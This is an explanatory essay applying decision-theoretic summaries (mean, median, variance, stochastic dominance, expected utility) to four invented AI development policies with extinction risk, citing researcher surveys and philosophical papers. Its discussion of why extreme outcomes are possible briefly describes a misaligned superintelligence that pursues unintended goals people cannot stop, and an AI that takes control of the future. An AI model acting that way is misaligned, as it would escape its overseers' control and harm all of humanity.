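# Mean, Median and Variance in Choosing Between Risky AI Policies

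## What do the mean, the median and the variance say about an AI policy?

Governments and companies make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) without knowing what the results will be. A rule that delays the most capable systems might prevent a disaster, or it might only postpone large gains in medicine and science. Decision theorists treat such a decision as a choice between gambles, each with a list of possible results and their probabilities. Here, a policy means a course of action on AI, described by the probability of each future it could lead to.

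People usually compare two such lists by reducing each to a single number. The mean is the average result, the median is the middle result, and the variance measures how widely the results spread around the mean. In many everyday gambles, the choice of number hardly matters, because the option with the better mean also has the better median and the spread is small. But many researchers think advanced AI could lead either to human extinction or to a very good future. When the possible results are that far apart, which policy looks better can depend on which of the three numbers is used.

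### Four invented policies

Calculating the mean, median or variance of possible futures requires a number for how good each future is. We call this number the future's value, and set it at 0 for extinction and 100 for a very good future. An improvement from 0 to 50 is then as large as one from 50 to 100. The plain mean averages these values directly, but some theories first apply a curved utility function, so that gains near the top count for less.

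Four example policies show how the summaries behave:

- Halt: developers stop building more capable systems. There is a 10% chance of value 0, an 80% chance of value 40 and a 10% chance of value 60.
- Tested: developers go ahead, but only as fast as safety testing allows. There is a 20% chance of value 0, a 50% chance of value 50 and a 30% chance of value 100.
- Fast: developers move quickly and keep some safeguards. There is a 45% chance of value 0 and a 55% chance of value 100.
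- Rushed: developers move quickly and drop most safeguards. There is a 55% chance of value 0 and a 45% chance of value 100.

These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and make the disagreements visible. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the real ones. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and describes the published estimates as speculation that gains false authority from being expressed as numbers. If that is right, it limits what anyone can conclude about a real policy from a calculation like the ones below. The comparison of the rules still holds, because it only requires applying each rule to the same gambles.

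Halt carries a 10% chance of extinction because stopping AI would leave other dangers in place, such as war and engineered diseases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that we can only choose between risky paths.

### Calculating the three summaries

The mean, which economists also call the expected value, is the sum of each value times its probability. For Halt that is 0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 38. The mean need not be a possible result, and none of Halt's possible futures has value 38.

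The median is a value with at least half the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. To find it, we order the outcomes from worst to best and add their probabilities until the total reaches one half. Halt has 10% of its probability at value 0 and 90% at value 40 or below, so the total passes one half at 40, which is its median.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Halt's outcomes lie 38, 2 and 22 points from its mean, so its variance is 0.1 × 38² + 0.8 × 2² + 0.1 × 22² = 144.4 + 3.2 + 48.4 = 196. Squaring makes distances above and below the mean count alike and gives large distances far more weight than small ones, so the 10% chance of extinction accounts for almost three quarters of Halt's variance. Because the variance is in squared points, people often use its square root, the standard deviation, which is 14 points for Halt.

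The same steps give the figures for the other policies.

| Policy | Mean | Median | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 38 | 40 | 196 | 14 |
| Tested | 55 | 50 | 1225 | 35 |
| Fast | 55 | 100 | 2475 | 49.7 |
| Rushed | 45 | 0 | 2475 | 49.7 |

Tested and Fast both have a mean of 55, but Fast has about twice the variance and a median of 100, compared with 50 for Tested. A decision-maker who looks only at the mean has no reason to prefer either policy. One who looks at the median picks Fast, and one who wants to avoid spread picks Tested. The chance of extinction is 20% under Tested and 45% under Fast. The equal means don't show this difference, and the medians make Fast look better despite its higher risk of extinction.

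Fast and Rushed have the same variance, 2475, because Rushed is Fast with the two probabilities swapped. Variance depends on how far outcomes lie from the mean, not on which side they lie, so it cannot distinguish a policy that probably ends well from one with the probabilities reversed. The medians are 100 for Fast and 0 for Rushed, as far apart as the scale allows. This gap is a little misleading, because the policies' probabilities of a good outcome differ by only ten percentage points, and the mean falls by only ten points, from 55 to 45.

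Rushed has the higher mean, 45 against 38, but Halt has the higher median, 40 against 0. Anyone who picks Rushed for its average gains seven points of mean value but accepts a more than 50% chance of extinction, while picking Halt for its median means giving up a 45% chance of a very good future. Replacing all three summaries with a threshold rule, which picks the policy most likely to reach some minimum value, would help only if the minimum were settled first, because Halt does best if the minimum is 40 and worst if it is 60.

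### How far the rankings depend on the scale

Doubling every value, or adding ten points to every value, doesn't change the order of the means, but changing the value of one kind of future relative to the others can. Suppose someone thinks a world without advanced AI is better than the example assumes, and gives Halt's most likely future 50 instead of 40. Halt's mean then rises to 46, above Rushed's. A similar change breaks the tie between Tested and Fast. If Tested's middle outcome is worth 60 instead of 50, its mean rises to 60, above Fast's.

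Ranking policies by their medians requires only the order of the futures from worst to best, so it is easier to apply when people agree on which futures are better but not on how much better. However, it ignores the size of those differences.

The bottom of the scale raises a harder problem, because extinction may not be the worst possible outcome. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophical paper on what people who care about the long-term future should prioritise, describes a future in which the resources of the whole solar system support an enormous number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. If extinction has value 0, that future must have a negative value. Suppose that five of the 45 percentage points of probability that Fast has at value 0 belong to such a future instead. The mean of Fast then drops from 55 to 50 if that future has value −100, and to 5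 if it has value −1,000. The median stays at 100 in both cases.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a reason to think there is no floor on how bad a future could be. The paper argues that a wonderful society ten times the size does not seem nearly ten times better, but a hellish one ten times the size does seem many times worse. Suppose that goodness has a ceiling, not far above a happy and peaceful version of ordinary human life, while badness has no floor. With roughly 10²² star systems within reach, the worst future would be so far below zero that even a one in 10²² chance of it would make the mean value of human survival negative. The paper presents this as a difficulty for the view that goodness has a ceiling, not as a case for extinction. It is also a problem for using the mean, because the ranking of policies could depend on probabilities far too small for anyone to estimate. The four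 example policies avoid this problem by leaving out every future worse than extinction.

### Existential catastrophe, and why people expect both extremes

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second half covers cases in which people survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions a global totalitarian regime that the world never escapes, and an AI that takes control and creates a future of almost no value but keeps *Homo sapiens* alive, much as people conserve giant pandas. Either future would have a value close to 0. In the four examples the term applies only to outcomes of value 0, though on a strict reading Halt's future of value 40 might also qualify if it lasts for ever and shuts out everything better.

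Fast and Rushed put all their probability on 0 and 100. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name Dichotomy for a similar view, that futures cluster near zero or near some high value, with few in between, and that no action can move them outside the two clusters. Bostrom has suggested one reason to believe it: any sufficiently good civilisation might improve over time until it ends up near the best possible track. The paper disagrees, arguing that a dictator with permanent control could produce a society of almost any quality, and that groups with different values might divide the resources of space between them, so the total could fall anywhere along the scale. These objections seem strong enough that a list of policies should include some with middling outcomes, such as Halt and Tested, though Fast and Rushed remain the clearest cases for studying survival against extinction.

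Both extremes can be expected from AI because a system much more capable than people at science and planning (a superintelligence) could use the same abilities to do a great deal of good or a great deal of harm. Bostrom's list of benefits includes cures for all diseases, therapies that reverse ageing, and help in avoiding wars and countering new weapons. The harm could come from misalignment, in which the system pursues goals its makers did not intend and people cannot stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Bostrom sets out to answer, regard that result as nearly certain. Other warnings are less certain. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

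Bostrom compares the decision to that of a heart patient who must choose between a dangerous operation and a disease that will eventually kill. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play loses nothing, whereas about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. The surgery analogy fits individuals better than it fits humanity, because everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine, but the species might continue for a very long time without one. Bostrom's paper deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist. A reader who also counts future generations may see far more to lose from developing superintelligence.

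Surveys suggest that many AI researchers hold both expectations at once. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Some questions concerned the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

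The same survey, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, offers something close to a real distribution over futures. Respondents on average gave a 23% probability to an extremely good impact, 29% to one that was good on balance, 21% to a more or less neutral one, 18% to one that was bad on balance and 9% to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Finding the median requires only ranking these outcomes from worst to best. The three worst add up to 48%, so the median falls just inside "on balance good". The mean also requires a value for each outcome. With values of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 100 from worst to best, which are again invented, the mean is 52.4, and different values for the three middle categories would move it by several points.

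Survey reports also use "mean" and "median" for the average and middle answers across people, which are easy to confuse with the mean and median across futures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that when Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures. The gap reflects disagreement among researchers, and the 5% is not the median outcome of any risky policy.

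In the next round of the survey, from December 2024, the median answer to that question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Only about one in ten invited researchers replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. When asked which pace of AI development over the following five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

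## What does variance mean when the outcomes are survival and extinction?

Some policies, like Fast and Rushed, can end only in survival or extinction. If survival has probability p and value V, and extinction has value 0, the mean is pV. Survival lies (1 − p)V above the mean and extinction lies pV below it, so the variance is p × (1 − p)²V² + (1 − p) × p²V², which simplifies to p(1 − p)V². For Fast this gives 0.55 × 0.45 × 100² = 2475, the same figure as before.

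For any given V, the chance of survival, p, determines the variance. The variance is zero if extinction is certain, highest at p = 0.5, and zero again if survival is certain.

| Extinction risk | Chance of survival | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.1V | 0.09V² |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5V | 0.25V² |
| 10% | 90% | 0.9V | 0.09V² |

A safety programme that cuts the risk of extinction from 90% to 50% raises the variance from 0.09V² to 0.25V². Cutting the risk again, from 50% to 10%, returns the variance to 0.09V². Each cut removes 40 percentage points of extinction risk, but someone who took low variance as a sign of safety would oppose the first and welcome the second.

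In the two-outcome case, variance therefore adds no information once p is known. Anyone who prefers survival to extinction wants the highest possible p, whatever the variance. People who call a policy "high variance" because it might kill everyone often mean that the chance of extinction is high, and it would be clearer to give that chance.

Variance can also rise without any increase in danger. Suppose survival has a 90% chance and extinction has a value of 0. If the value of survival rises from 50 to 100, the variance rises from 225 to 900, but the chance of extinction is still 10%.

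### Spreading the outcomes without changing the mean

With three or more outcomes, two policies can have the same mean but spread probability around it differently. For example, Tested and Fast have the same mean, but Tested has half its probability at the middle value of 50, while Fast has none there.

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, compared four definitions of what makes one gamble riskier than another with the same mean. The riskier gamble could be the one that equals the other plus random noise, the one with more probability at the extremes, the one that every risk-averse person likes less, or the one with the higher variance. They proved that the first three definitions always agree with each other, but that ranking by variance sometimes gives a different result.

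A mean-preserving spread moves probability from the middle of a gamble to its extremes without changing the mean. Fast is a mean-preserving spread of Tested. Tested has a 50% chance of value 50, and Fast moves 25 percentage points of that chance down to value 0 and the other 25 up to value 100. This raises the chance of value 0 from 20% to 45% and the chance of value 100 from 30% to 55%. The mean stays at 55 because equal amounts of probability move 50 points down and 50 points up.

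The spread is easy to see in this example. For longer lists of outcomes, Rothschild and Stiglitz give a test that uses cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance of an outcome at or below a given value. Working from the bottom of the scale to the top, we subtract Tested's cumulative probability from Fast's at each value, multiply the difference by the width of the range where it holds, and add the result to a running total.

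| Range of values | Tested: chance of this value or less | Fast: chance of this value or less | Difference | Running total at the end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to just below 50 | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.25 | 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 |
| 50 to just below 100 | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.25 | 12.5 − 0.25 × 50 = 0 |

The running total ends at exactly zero, which means the two policies have the same mean. It also never drops below zero, which means that, counting up from the worst outcome, Fast always has at least as much accumulated probability of bad results as Tested. Together, these two conditions make Fast a mean-preserving spread of Tested.

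In expected utility theory, a decision-maker applies a utility function to each outcome and picks the policy with the highest average utility. A decision-maker is risk-averse if each extra point of value adds less utility than the one before. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that every risk-averse decision-maker, whether slightly or extremely so, prefers a gamble to any mean-preserving spread of it, which is a much stronger result than a comparison of variances.

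Tested and Fast differ only in half of cases, where Tested gives a sure 50 and Fast gives a fair coin toss between 0 and 100. A risk-averse person prefers the sure 50, and so prefers Tested. If utility is the square root of value, for example, Tested has an expected utility of 0.5 × 7.07 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5, compared with 5.5 for Fast.

In *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, a comment on the original paper, Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) corrected an error in how the general proof constructed the spreads and confirmed that all of the paper's conclusions still hold. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) also corrected a mistake in the proof, using a simpler definition in which a spread changes the probability at three points instead of four. The change from Tested to Fast is a three-point spread.

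If someone is risk-averse and maximises expected utility, the theorem lets us predict this choice without knowing anything else about their utility function. It doesn't imply that anyone should be risk-averse, and a person who cares only about the mean is still indifferent between Tested and Fast.

### Which policies can everyone who is risk-averse agree on?

Second-order stochastic dominance extends the comparison to policies with different means. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stochastic Dominance* says that one gamble dominates another if every risk-averse decision-maker whose utility never falls as outcomes improve likes the first at least as much as the second. The running total still can't fall below zero, but it no longer has to end at zero.

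In the example, the dominance test ranks Tested above Fast and Fast above Rushed. It cannot rank Halt against any of them, so it leaves open the choice between Halt and Tested, which is arguably the hardest choice among the four policies. Halt has the lowest risk of extinction, so someone who cares enough about avoiding the worst outcome will choose it, but it also has the lowest mean, so someone who is only slightly risk-averse will not.

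When two policies have equal means, comparing their variances favors one of them unless the variances are also equal. This makes variance look more useful than it is. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of extinction, which has value 0, and a 90% chance of value 50. Another has no chance of extinction, a 75% chance of value 30 and a 25% chance of value 90. Both have a mean of 45, but the first has a variance of 225 and the second has a variance of 675, so choosing the lower variance would mean choosing the policy that might cause extinction.

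A rule that minimises variance picks the policy that might end in extinction. Some risk-averse people would agree with that choice, but others would not. For example, someone who fully values every point up to 30 and gives no weight to points above that would prefer the safer policy, because its expected utility is 30 rather than 27. It is strange to count the safer policy's extra variance against it, since that variance comes from its chance of a very good future.

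### Can we trade the mean against the variance?

The best-known method that uses variance is Harry Markowitz's 1952 method for choosing investments, which became standard in finance. As Johnstone and Lindley (2013) describe it in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, an investor records only the mean and standard deviation of each possible investment, and discards any investment if another has a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation. The investor then chooses among the rest according to how much extra mean return would make up for a larger standard deviation.

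Comparing mean and variance gives sensible results for the four example policies. Tested has a higher mean and a lower variance than Rushed, and the same mean as Fast with half the variance, so only Halt and Tested remain as options. To choose between them, we need a way to trade mean against variance. A simple one is to subtract a penalty from the mean for each unit of variance. Halt then scores 38 minus 196 times the penalty, and Tested scores 55 minus 1225 times the penalty. Tested scores higher if the penalty is below about 0.0165, and Halt does if it is above.

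With other gambles, the variance penalty can favor the worse option. Suppose the choice is between a sure 10 and a gamble with a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of 100. The gamble can never turn out worse than the sure 10, and it might turn out much better. Its mean is 19 and its variance is 0.9 × 9² + 0.1 × 81² = 729. With a penalty of 0.05 per unit of variance, the gamble scores 19 − 36.45 = −17.45 and the sure 10 scores 10. The chance of winning 90 extra points lowers the gamble's score because the prize is so far from the mean.

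The Norwegian economist Karl Borch raised this kind of objection in 1969. Johnstone and Lindley illustrate it with two lottery tickets. Each has a 50% chance of losing 5, but one pays 25 if it wins and the other pays 45. The first has a mean of 10 and a variance of 225, and the second has a mean of 20 and a variance of 625. Nobody should be indifferent between them, because the second is better. But an investor who ranks investments by mean and variance might well decide that 10 extra points of mean exactly offset 400 extra units of variance, and would then have to rate the two tickets equally.

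Borch showed how to build a pair like this for any two different combinations of mean and variance that someone claims are equally good. He concluded that rational people cannot trade mean against variance. Johnstone and Lindley think this goes too far, because a person could still reasonably be indifferent between some other pair of investments with those same means and variances. The mean and variance leave out information that sometimes determines which investment is better.

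Penalizing variance has worse consequences when extinction is possible than when it leads someone to reject a lottery ticket. With the penalty still at 0.05 and survival still valued at 100, a policy that makes extinction certain has a mean and variance of 0, so it scores 0. A policy with a 50% chance of survival scores 50 − 125 = −75. Certain extinction outscores every two-outcome policy with a chance of survival above zero but below 80%. It even outscores Tested, which has a score of −6.25.

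A penalty of 0.01 or less avoids this result, because a higher chance of survival then always improves the score of a two-outcome policy. But the choice switches from Tested to Halt only at a penalty of 0.0165. In this example, any variance penalty large enough to favour Halt therefore also makes certain extinction score higher than a small chance of survival.

### When does ranking by mean and variance work?

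Defenders of the method have two good replies. One is that it agrees with expected utility if the utility function is quadratic, meaning that it contains the value and its square but no higher powers. For a value v on a scale from 0 to 100, we could use v − v²/200, which flattens but keeps rising all the way to 100. The average of the squared values equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so expected utility depends only on the mean and the variance. The expected utility is 33.75 for Tested, 29.8 for Halt, 27.5 for Fast and 22.5 for Rushed.

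The absurd preference for extinction also disappears. Every two-outcome policy with survival at value 100 now scores 50 times its chance of survival, so a higher chance is always better. But the quadratic function is only one way to be risk-averse. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that with any other bending function, ranking by variance puts some gambles with equal means in the wrong order.

The other reply is that the method works when the options' distributions all have the same shape and differ only in their position on the scale and how far they are stretched. The mean and standard deviation then identify each distribution completely. Bell curves are the familiar example, and they can reasonably approximate the returns on some investments. Rothschild and Stiglitz accept this defence, which they credit to James Tobin, but call its restrictions very severe.

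Extinction gambles don't fit those restrictions. Moving a distribution along the scale would change the value of extinction, which stays at 0 under every policy. Stretching a distribution changes the distances between outcomes but not their probabilities, so it can't turn a 45% risk of extinction into a 10% risk. Two of these gambles have the same shape only if their chances of survival are equal, and then the one with the better future is preferable.

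Risks that the policy doesn't affect make the restrictions tighter. *Variance Vulnerability, Background Risks, and Mean-Variance Preferences*, a 2003 paper in *The Geneva Risk and Insurance Review*, considers an agent who also faces independent risks from elsewhere. The method is then compatible with expected utility only if the distribution is multivariate normal, a bell curve for several quantities at once. A planner who must allow for an unrelated pandemic or war while choosing an AI policy is in a similar position, but the outcomes look nothing like a bell curve.

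### Spread across people and spread across futures

A risk can be spread across people as well as across possible futures. Suppose one disaster is certain to kill exactly a tenth of the population, chosen at random, and another has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Each person has a 10% chance of dying in either case, and the expected number of deaths is the same, 800 million in a population of eight billion. But the number of deaths has no variance in the first disaster and a standard deviation of 2.4 billion in the second.

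The variance in the number of deaths depends largely on whether people's risks are linked. If eight billion people each faced a separate 10% risk of death, the number of deaths would be very close to 800 million, with a standard deviation of only about 27,000. The same individual risk produces a chance of extinction only when a single cause can kill everyone together.

The model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), an economic study of growth and existential risk, treats the death of 10% of the population in each period as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction, because each individual has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Jones notes that many people feel the two risks are not equivalent, and that accounting for this could lower the extinction risk a planner should accept.

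One reason to distinguish a certain loss of a tenth of the population from a one-tenth chance of extinction is that the survivors of a partial disaster can rebuild and have descendants. Suppose a world that loses a tenth of its people still has a long-run value of 95, a world that escapes disaster has 100, and extinction has 0. The certain loss then has a mean of 95 and the chance of extinction has a mean of 90, so someone can prefer the certain loss without any special dislike of variance. This argument is much weaker for someone who counts only people alive now.

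Another reason could be catastrophe aversion, a dislike of many deaths happening together even when the expected number of deaths stays the same. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define a catastrophe-averse person as one who prefers the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths when one is a mean-preserving spread of the other. They note that the US President and Vice President avoid travelling together so that a single crash cannot kill both.

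But in other cases it seems better to share a risk. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that they all die and a 75% chance that they all live. Schelling thought they should fly together, because each person's risk is the same either way and almost nobody would be left grieving. The two disasters above have the same structure, with a tenth in place of a quarter. Extinction would also leave nobody grieving, but most people would find little comfort in that because there would be no future generations either.

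The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three problems that each have an expected toll of 200 deaths. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because he thinks losing 200 million people, about two thirds of the US population at the time, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200.

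### Do people dislike large catastrophes more?

The surveys that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed mostly found the opposite attitude to Sunstein's. In one study, 222 people considered 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground. 20% thought the deaths were worse if they happened in a single accident, and 67% thought separate accidents were worse. In another, more than 70% of several hundred students would rather reduce the number of accidents that kill one person than the number of accidents that kill 300.

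The answers also depend heavily on wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. One would certainly leave 400 dead and 200 alive, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain result was chosen by 72% of people when the question described lives saved, but by only 22% when it described deaths. In a later version that mentioned both, 43% chose it.

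We can learn little about extinction from these findings. The questions were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people, so a "catastrophe" could be a bad train crash. The participants may also have been thinking about fairness. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked whether it is better for one unidentified person in a group to die for certain, or for everyone in the group to face a small independent risk with the same expected number of deaths. Most people chose the certain death, which avoids the possibility of several deaths. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose to share the risk.

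Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that fairness and catastrophe aversion can conflict. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, it would seem fairer to give each an independent 50% risk. But that replaces one certain death with a 25% chance of no deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. Making the risks equal spreads out the number of deaths, so anyone who always prefers equal risks must sometimes accept a greater chance of the worst result.

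Keeney's proof assumes that the risks are independent, and Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) argue in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes. If a coin toss decides which of the two people dies, each has a 50% risk, but exactly one dies. When people's risks are linked, equal risks are compatible with any amount of spread in the number of deaths. A policy that might cause extinction can expose everyone to the same risk, but so can a safer policy, so fairness gives no reason to choose the more dangerous one.

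Rheinberger and Treich leave open whether society should be averse to catastrophe. They note that a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing will be neutral, as will a standard cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum of money. Some people instead want everyone to end up equally well off, and outcomes are most equal when nobody dies or everybody does. A family may choose to fly together for that reason, but it seems a poor justification for exposing all of humanity to the same risk of extinction.

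## Why maximise an average when the choice is made only once?

People who rank policies by their mean often appeal to long-run results. If a gambler takes the same bet thousands of times, and the results don't affect one another, the average result per bet will almost certainly be close to the mean of a single bet. This is the law of large numbers, which casinos rely on for their profits.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out several weaknesses in this defence. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, so it isn't clear why the results of thousands of similar choices should matter to them. The defence also requires the bets to be independent, and many real risks are not. A failed course of antibiotics makes the next course more likely to fail, because resistant bacteria spread through the body. A choice that risks extinction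 is neither repeated many times nor independent of later choices. If humanity chooses Fast, it gets either 0 or 100, never the mean of 55, and after a 0 there are no later rounds to make up the loss.

Repetition is a weaker reason for maximising an average than it seems, even for ordinary bets. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson recalled offering his lunch colleagues a coin toss that paid $200 for a win and cost $100 for a loss. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The series has a better than 99% chance of ending in profit, though it could lose $10,000. Samuelson proved that anyone who maximises expected utility, and would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series could reach, must also refuse the series. Such a person would refuse the last toss. The toss before it is then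 effectively the last, so they would refuse that one too, and so on back to the start.

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2. Insurance works this way, by dividing a risk into small shares. Humanity can't divide the risk of extinction into hundredths and take them one at a time, so a defence of maximising the mean has to apply to a single large gamble.

### An argument that needs only one choice

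John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave such a defence in 1944. They set out four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences between gambles, and proved that anyone whose preferences meet them chooses as if maximising the mean of some utility function.

Two of the axioms, completeness and transitivity, concern order. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two gambles. Transitivity requires that someone who likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, also likes C at least as much as A. The usual defence of transitivity is that a person who breaks it can lose money for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes someone who will swap A for B and B for C, and then pay to swap C for A, which leaves them with A again but less money.

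The continuity axiom rules out treating any outcome as so bad that no chance of it is small enough to accept. As the encyclopedia notes, many people who think they would never risk their lives for $10 would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death. Someone who would reject every possible benefit of AI to avoid any increase in the risk of extinction, however small, violates this axiom.

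Independence requires people to ignore whatever two gambles have in common. Suppose someone prefers Tested to Halt, and then learns that there is a 30% chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity before either policy has any effect. The choice of policy matters only if the asteroid misses, and in that case the person faces the original choice, so Independence requires them to still prefer Tested. The principle seems hard to deny in the abstract, but many people violate it in some famous examples without seeming irrational, and several rival theories of risk reject it.

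We can see how the axioms lead to a mean by applying them to the four policies. We treat extinction as the worst outcome and the future of value 100 as the best. For each outcome in between, continuity guarantees that some chance of the best outcome, with extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as having that outcome for certain. Suppose this chance is 63.2% for a future of value 40, 70.7% for value 50 and 77.5% for value 60.

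Independence then lets us replace each middling outcome with the gamble that is equally good. Tested has a 50% chance of value 50, and replacing that outcome with a 70.7% chance of value 100 gives Tested a total chance of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.707 = 65.4% of value 100. The same replacement gives Halt 58.3%. Fast and Rushed have no middling outcomes, so they stay at 55% and 45%. All four policies are now gambles between value 100 and extinction, so anyone who prefers value 100 should pick the policy with the highest chance of it, which is Tested. The percentage for each outcome is its utility, and the total for each policy is its expected utility. This argument for maximising expected utility does not depend on the choice being repeated.

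The theorem does not determine the utilities. A person who answers 50% for value 50, 40% for value 40 and so on ranks policies by the plain mean and is indifferent between Tested and Fast. Someone who answers 70.7% for value 50 prefers Tested. Both satisfy every axiom, so the theorem supports maximising mean utility, but not necessarily the mean of the values from 0 to 100.

### Can it be right to choose a probable loss?

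Even people who accept the axioms may hesitate to choose the policy with the higher expected utility when it will probably turn out badly. In *On expected utility, part 2*, Joe Carlsmith considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble will almost certainly save nobody, but Carlsmith still thinks it is the better choice because saving 1,000 lives matters so much. He offers three arguments to make this easier to accept.

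The most general argument breaks the long shot into a series of coin tosses, none of which looks reckless because each has a 50% chance of success. Suppose someone thinks saving one life for certain is no better than a coin toss that saves two or none, saving two is no better than a toss for four, and so on. After seven steps, one certain life is no better than a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is better than that, because it is more likely to succeed and would save more lives.

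Another argument turns the gamble into a sure thing. Imagine an urn with 100 numbered balls, where all 1,000 people are saved if ball 1 is drawn. It can't matter whether Bob, one of the 1,000, is saved if ball 1 is drawn or if ball 2 is, since the two are equally likely. If we keep reassigning people this way, we can end up with ten people on each ball. Ten people then survive whichever ball is drawn, which is clearly better than saving one.

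Carlsmith also asks what the people in danger would want. If 1,000 people are drowning, saving one at random gives each a 0.1% chance of survival and the gamble gives each a 1% chance, so all of them would vote for the gamble.

These arguments are convincing about rescue but don't transfer easily to extinction. The argument that moves Bob from one ball to another relies on his survival being worth the same whether or not everyone else survives. Carlsmith acknowledges that lives saved are an easy case because their values add up separately. But if everyone else is dead, a few survivors may be worth far more than the same number in a crowded world, because they could rebuild. The vote doesn't resolve much either, because under Fast or Halt everyone lives or dies together, and each voter would still have to weigh a higher risk of death against a better life. Carlsmith's conclusion supports a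 career spent trying to prevent a 1% risk of extinction, which will probably make no difference, but the same reasoning could also support Rushed, which will probably kill everyone, if its good outcome were good enough.

The main objection to the coin-toss argument is that it can be extended without limit. With 100 tosses instead of seven, it implies that saving one life for certain is no better than a chance of less than one in 10³⁰ of saving about 10³⁰ people. Carlsmith calls this kind of result a red flag and takes it as one reason to be interested in utility functions with an upper limit.

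A reader replying to the essay said that in a real emergency they might save the one life, because they would doubt that the chance of saving the 1,000 was 1%. The estimated probabilities for AI policies deserve at least as much doubt. This is a reason to question the estimates, but it applies to every rule that uses probabilities.

### Curved utility and the certainty equivalent

In expected utility theory, a person's caution about risk comes from the shape of the utility function. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli gave the example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. He argued that a rich man could sensibly buy it for 9,000 ducats but a pauper should not, because each extra ducat is worth less to a person who already has many. A graph of utility against wealth therefore rises but gets flatter.

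The square root, which we used earlier to compare Tested and Fast, has this shape. The scores in the table are averages of the square roots of the outcomes, and they equal the percentages from the previous example divided by ten. Tested again scores higher than Fast, and so does Halt, even though Halt has the lowest mean.

| Policy | Mean value | Expected utility | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
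| Tested | 55 | 6.54 | 42.71 |
| Halt | 38 | 5.83 | 34.04 |
| Fast | 55 | 5.50 | 30.25 |
| Rushed | 45 | 4.50 | 20.25 |

Utility scores are hard to interpret, so economists often convert them back into the original units. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure outcome that a person would find exactly as good. With square-root utility, Fast has an expected utility of 5.50, so its certainty equivalent is 5.50² = 30.25. Someone with this utility function would give up Fast for any guaranteed future better than 30.25, even though Fast's mean is 55. The gap of almost 25 points is the most that person would give up from the mean to avoid the risk. For Halt the gap is only four points.

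A stronger bend would put Halt first. If utility is the fourth root of value, Halt scores 2.29 and Tested 2.28. Economists measure the bend with a number called gamma, which is 0.5 for the square root and 0.75 for the fourth root. The gamma values in economic models come from choices about consumption, so they can't simply be applied to a scale that measures how good the whole future is.

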